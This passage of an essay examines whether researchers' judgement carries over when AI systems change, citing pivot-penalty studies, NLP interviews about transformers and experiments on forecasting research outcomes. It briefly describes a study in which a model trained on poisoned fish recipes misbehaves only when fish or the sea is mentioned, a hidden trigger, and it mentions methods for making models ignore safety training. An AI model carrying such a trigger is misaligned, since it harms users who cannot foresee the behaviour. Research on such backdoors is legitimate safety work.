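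### What happens to scientists who move

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used records of millions of scientific papers and patents to study what happens when people change topic. They measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the same scientist had cited before. The distance runs from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap. If a researcher has always cited journals A and B equally, and her new paper cites A and C equally, the distance is 0.5.

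The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, measured by citations. The decline was steep, appeared in nearly every field and had grown over about five decades. On its face, this supports the view that research taste weakens with distance from familiar topics.

Citations depend on several things besides taste, though. A newcomer may choose a good problem and still have few readers because nobody in the field knows her. She may also lack the skill to carry out a good idea, or work on something few people care about yet. A weak paper on a fashionable topic can collect many citations. The measure of distance is also poorly suited to a change of architecture. Papers on image classifiers and on language models often cite the same machine-learning conferences, so a move that forced a researcher to replace half her methods might count as a short one.

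Applicants to PhD programmes have little reputation to lose, so studying them avoids some of these complications. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who were changing discipline faced a penalty in admissions. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline appeared to reduce the penalty by roughly three-quarters, although the evidence is only suggestive. Connections therefore seem to matter even before a career starts.

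Students admitted from outside the discipline were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce work of exceptional impact. If admissions committees were merely prejudiced against outsiders, those they admitted should have been unusually good and done better. The outsiders therefore probably lacked something real, such as training in the field. But an applicant who changes discipline has more to learn than an interpretability researcher who moves from one neural network to another, and students drop out for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

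### When language processing was overturned

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which tries to make computers handle human language, went through a change much closer to the one in AI safety. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them about the years since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer.

Several experienced researchers misjudged the transformer. R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers teammates dismissing transformers as "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin thought the design was conceptually wrong for language, and still does, but he had not realised that such a model could do amazing things with enough data. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls one of the transformer's inventors stressing how little his design owed to any insight about language. What these researchers knew put them at a disadvantage,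 as it had the bridge experts. Lawrence Chan had made a similar mistake with his tree-shaped network.

The transformer itself made fewer of language researchers' problems obsolete than the models people later built with it. BERT, a Google transformer that broke records on language tasks, ended many projects in 2018. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, problems that a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. All three systems are transformers, and they made these problems obsolete mostly through greater size and different training within that architecture.

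These researchers lost the part of taste that Olah kept, probably because of how they had framed their problems. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, used to do a lot of work on deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. That kind of problem is solved once a computer can do the task. Olah's question, how a network produces its answers, remains open however well the network performs, and it becomes more pressing if people use the network more.

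Some problems in NLP lasted for a similar reason. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India works on making language technology useful to people who do not speak English. After ChatGPT, the first idea in India was to let a model work in English and translate the result. But an arithmetic question about sharing a key lime pie, translated literally into Hindi, would puzzle most readers because few people in India know what key lime pie is. Bali became more interested in this problem as the models improved.

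*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) looks for lasting problems by going back to 2005, when machine translation researchers began using very large n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. That change, like the later arrival of large language models, left people without enormous computers wondering what they could still contribute. Saphra and colleagues argue that certain problems outlasted it and are still open, including how to evaluate systems realistically. A researcher could check her own choices by asking whether a question survived the last change of system. However, two changes are not many to generalise from, and people who look for continuity tend to find some.

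Judgement of evidence held up well in at least one case. When Potts's group got early access to GPT-3, he planned to expose it as a "party trick" with logic questions it could not have memorised. It kept answering them, and he told his group that he had been wrong. His expectation came from older systems, but he had chosen a test that could refute it.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results that people submitted to a public ranking of language systems, and noticed early that progress came increasingly from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better than BERT. Bowman's success may owe as much to his position as to his research taste, because he saw every result submitted to the ranking.

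The interviewees disagreed about how deep the change was. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen does not regard it as a paradigm shift. She says the premise since about 2013 has been to train a system on a large amount of text and apply what it learned to something else, and that only architectures and fashions have changed. The transformer may have been like renaming the suits in bridge for researchers who already worked from that premise, but it was more like a change to the rules for those whose methods depended on grammar.

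### Predicting which idea will work

A more direct test of a researcher's judgement than an interview is to describe two ideas, ask which will work better, and compare the answer with the result. This can show how often the researcher is right, which interviews can't. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

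Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, assigned five to each of five topics and gave them 45 pairs in all. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote of the five experts on each topic was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would give. Using only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on the same pairs.

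The experts did not agree much either. An individual's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Random guessing would get between 16 and 29 right about 95% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the system beats chance. Its score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence. The system also had to give the same answer when the two ideas appeared in reverse order, or the pair counted as wrong, while the experts answered only once.

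These results bear on Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition to develop. The system's 77% accuracy suggests that research has regularities to learn, at least in published results, and that human experts see too few outcomes to learn them. Some of these regularities may come from publishing, since a paper usually presents a new method that beats its rivals. But Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and it was right on 63.6% of a small set of unpublished ideas.

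The experts' one identifiable weakness was that, unlike the trained model, they often chose the more mathematically complicated idea when it was the one that failed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's rule against directions that need a lot of mathematics would have helped them in those cases.

Another comparison is relevant to whether taste survives. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge ended in September 2021. Its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, whereas GPT-4.1, with knowledge up to June 2024, went from 51.9% to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues suspect that recent knowledge of the field accounts for part of the gap. If so, thousands of examples of what works could not make up for out-of-date knowledge of the subject. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to its older knowledge.

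*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026) tests a different decision, the choice of follow-up experiments. The study reduced each of four recent AI safety papers to its main finding and asked language models to propose the missing experiments. Another model judged whether each proposal matched an experiment the researchers had run. With up to 64 proposals at a time, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another.

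The difficult paper, *Conditional Misalignment*, showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes seems well behaved until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. Models proposed the obvious extensions, such as changing the proportions of the mixture, but none predicted the other five findings, which concerned a training technique called inoculation prompting. They also proposed reasonable alternatives, such as testing how closely a word must be related to fish to trigger the bad behaviour. A researcher with excellent taste might have proposed the same experiments and scored just as badly.

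The test therefore measures how predictable a paper is at least as much as how good the predictor is. It had no human participants, and how much a model recovered often varied considerably between attempts. A commenter also showed that the check for memorised papers was faulty, because it flagged two older models as remembering a paper published after their training. The authors accepted this, and both they and the commenter thought memorisation had probably not affected the main results.

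### A test before and after a move

The same method could measure whether taste survives a change of system. Researchers about to move from image classifiers to language models would judge pairs of ideas, some about image classifiers and some about language models. Able newcomers with little experience of either would judge the same pairs. Suppose the movers got 70% right on image classifiers and 60% on language models, while the newcomers got 58% on both. The movers' advantage would be 12 points on image classifiers but only 2 on language models. Without the newcomers' scores, we couldn't tell whether the movers did worse on language models because their judgement didn't carry over or because those pairs were harder.

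Each part of taste needs its own questions. For choice of experiment, the researchers could predict which of two methods will work, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. For judgement of evidence, they could read two published results and predict which will hold up when somebody adds a missing control. Results on saliency maps and sparse autoencoders would have been good examples. Choice of problem is the hardest to test, because the answer may take ten years and later researchers may disagree about it.

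Repeating the test a year or two after the move would show how fast each part recovers. The researchers would have to record their answers before anyone knew the results. Olah and Turner have already read the results, so they can't be tested this way now.

The sample size needed is also an obstacle. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 judgements on each kind of system. At nine minutes per judgement, that is more than 50 hours of experts' time for each kind. In practice it would take rather more, because judgements from the same person are not independent.

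Measuring taste by agreement with other experts avoids the wait for outcomes, but it can reward copying their personal preferences. Baig and colleagues found that the best model they tested matched safety researchers' preferences 60% of the time. When models were shown examples of the researchers' earlier scores, they often just looked for techniques that a particular person liked. A newcomer to a research group could do the same. The ten researchers in the study had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so few of them can have done much safety work before language models dominated the field.

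An easier first step would be to test models instead of people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark rankings. If a dataset like this covers enough kinds of system, researchers could train a model only on results about one kind and test it on another, to see whether knowledge of what works on image classifiers, for example, helps predict what works on language models. This would not show whether people carry such knowledge over, or whether they can tell when to stop relying on it.

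### Who writes about a move, and when

Until somebody runs such a test, most of the evidence is researchers' own accounts, and people whose move went badly seldom write one. This can make taste seem to survive much more often than it does. Suppose 100 researchers change systems and taste survives in 30 of them. If half of those 30 publish an account but only 5% of the other 70 do, readers will find about 15 successes and three or four failures. They will conclude that taste survives about 80% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

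Turner and Garriga-Alonso have both described years of work that they regret, so some failures are on record. But both were still active researchers when they wrote, and each had found a direction he preferred. People who left the field after a bad move have less reason to explain it, and fewer readers if they do.

The NLP interviews have the same weakness, although Quanta Magazine included students and people who had left the field. Most of the 19 people interviewed have good positions in universities or companies. Liam Dugan, a PhD student at Pennsylvania, says nobody he knew quit after ChatGPT, but some people were "quiet quitting", dragging their feet or becoming cynical. None of the 19 describes doing this.

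Memory adds another distortion, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it. Nazneen Rajani, who was Mooney's student in 2017, recalls that he was unimpressed when their reading group discussed the transformer paper, while she and others thought it seemed like a turning point. She may remember this correctly, but she told the story after transformers had become dominant, and nobody has produced a note from the meeting. Writing a forecast down does not fully prevent this problem, since Turner later misdescribed his own forecast about steering.

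Admissions of error look more trustworthy because they don't make the speaker look good, but they can turn into claims that nobody could have known. Callison-Burch says he did not predict ChatGPT and doubts that anyone did. Potts thinks it would have been very hard to tell from the transformer paper what was coming.

A survey from the time partly contradicts them. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, NLP researchers asked their community about 30 controversial positions, including that scaling up solves practically any important problem and that AI could soon bring revolutionary social change. Some respondents agreed. Dugan read the survey at his first conference, thought the people who believed such things sounded like "nutcases", and dismissed them. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), itself based on long retrospective interviews, notes that many survey respondents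 also feared that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value.

The survey, Olah's 2021 interview and the safety lists of 2016 and 2017 all record what people thought before the outcome. They deserve more weight than anything the same people said later about why they chose as they did. The survey still does not prove that the believers had better taste, because in a large enough group some people will hold almost any view.
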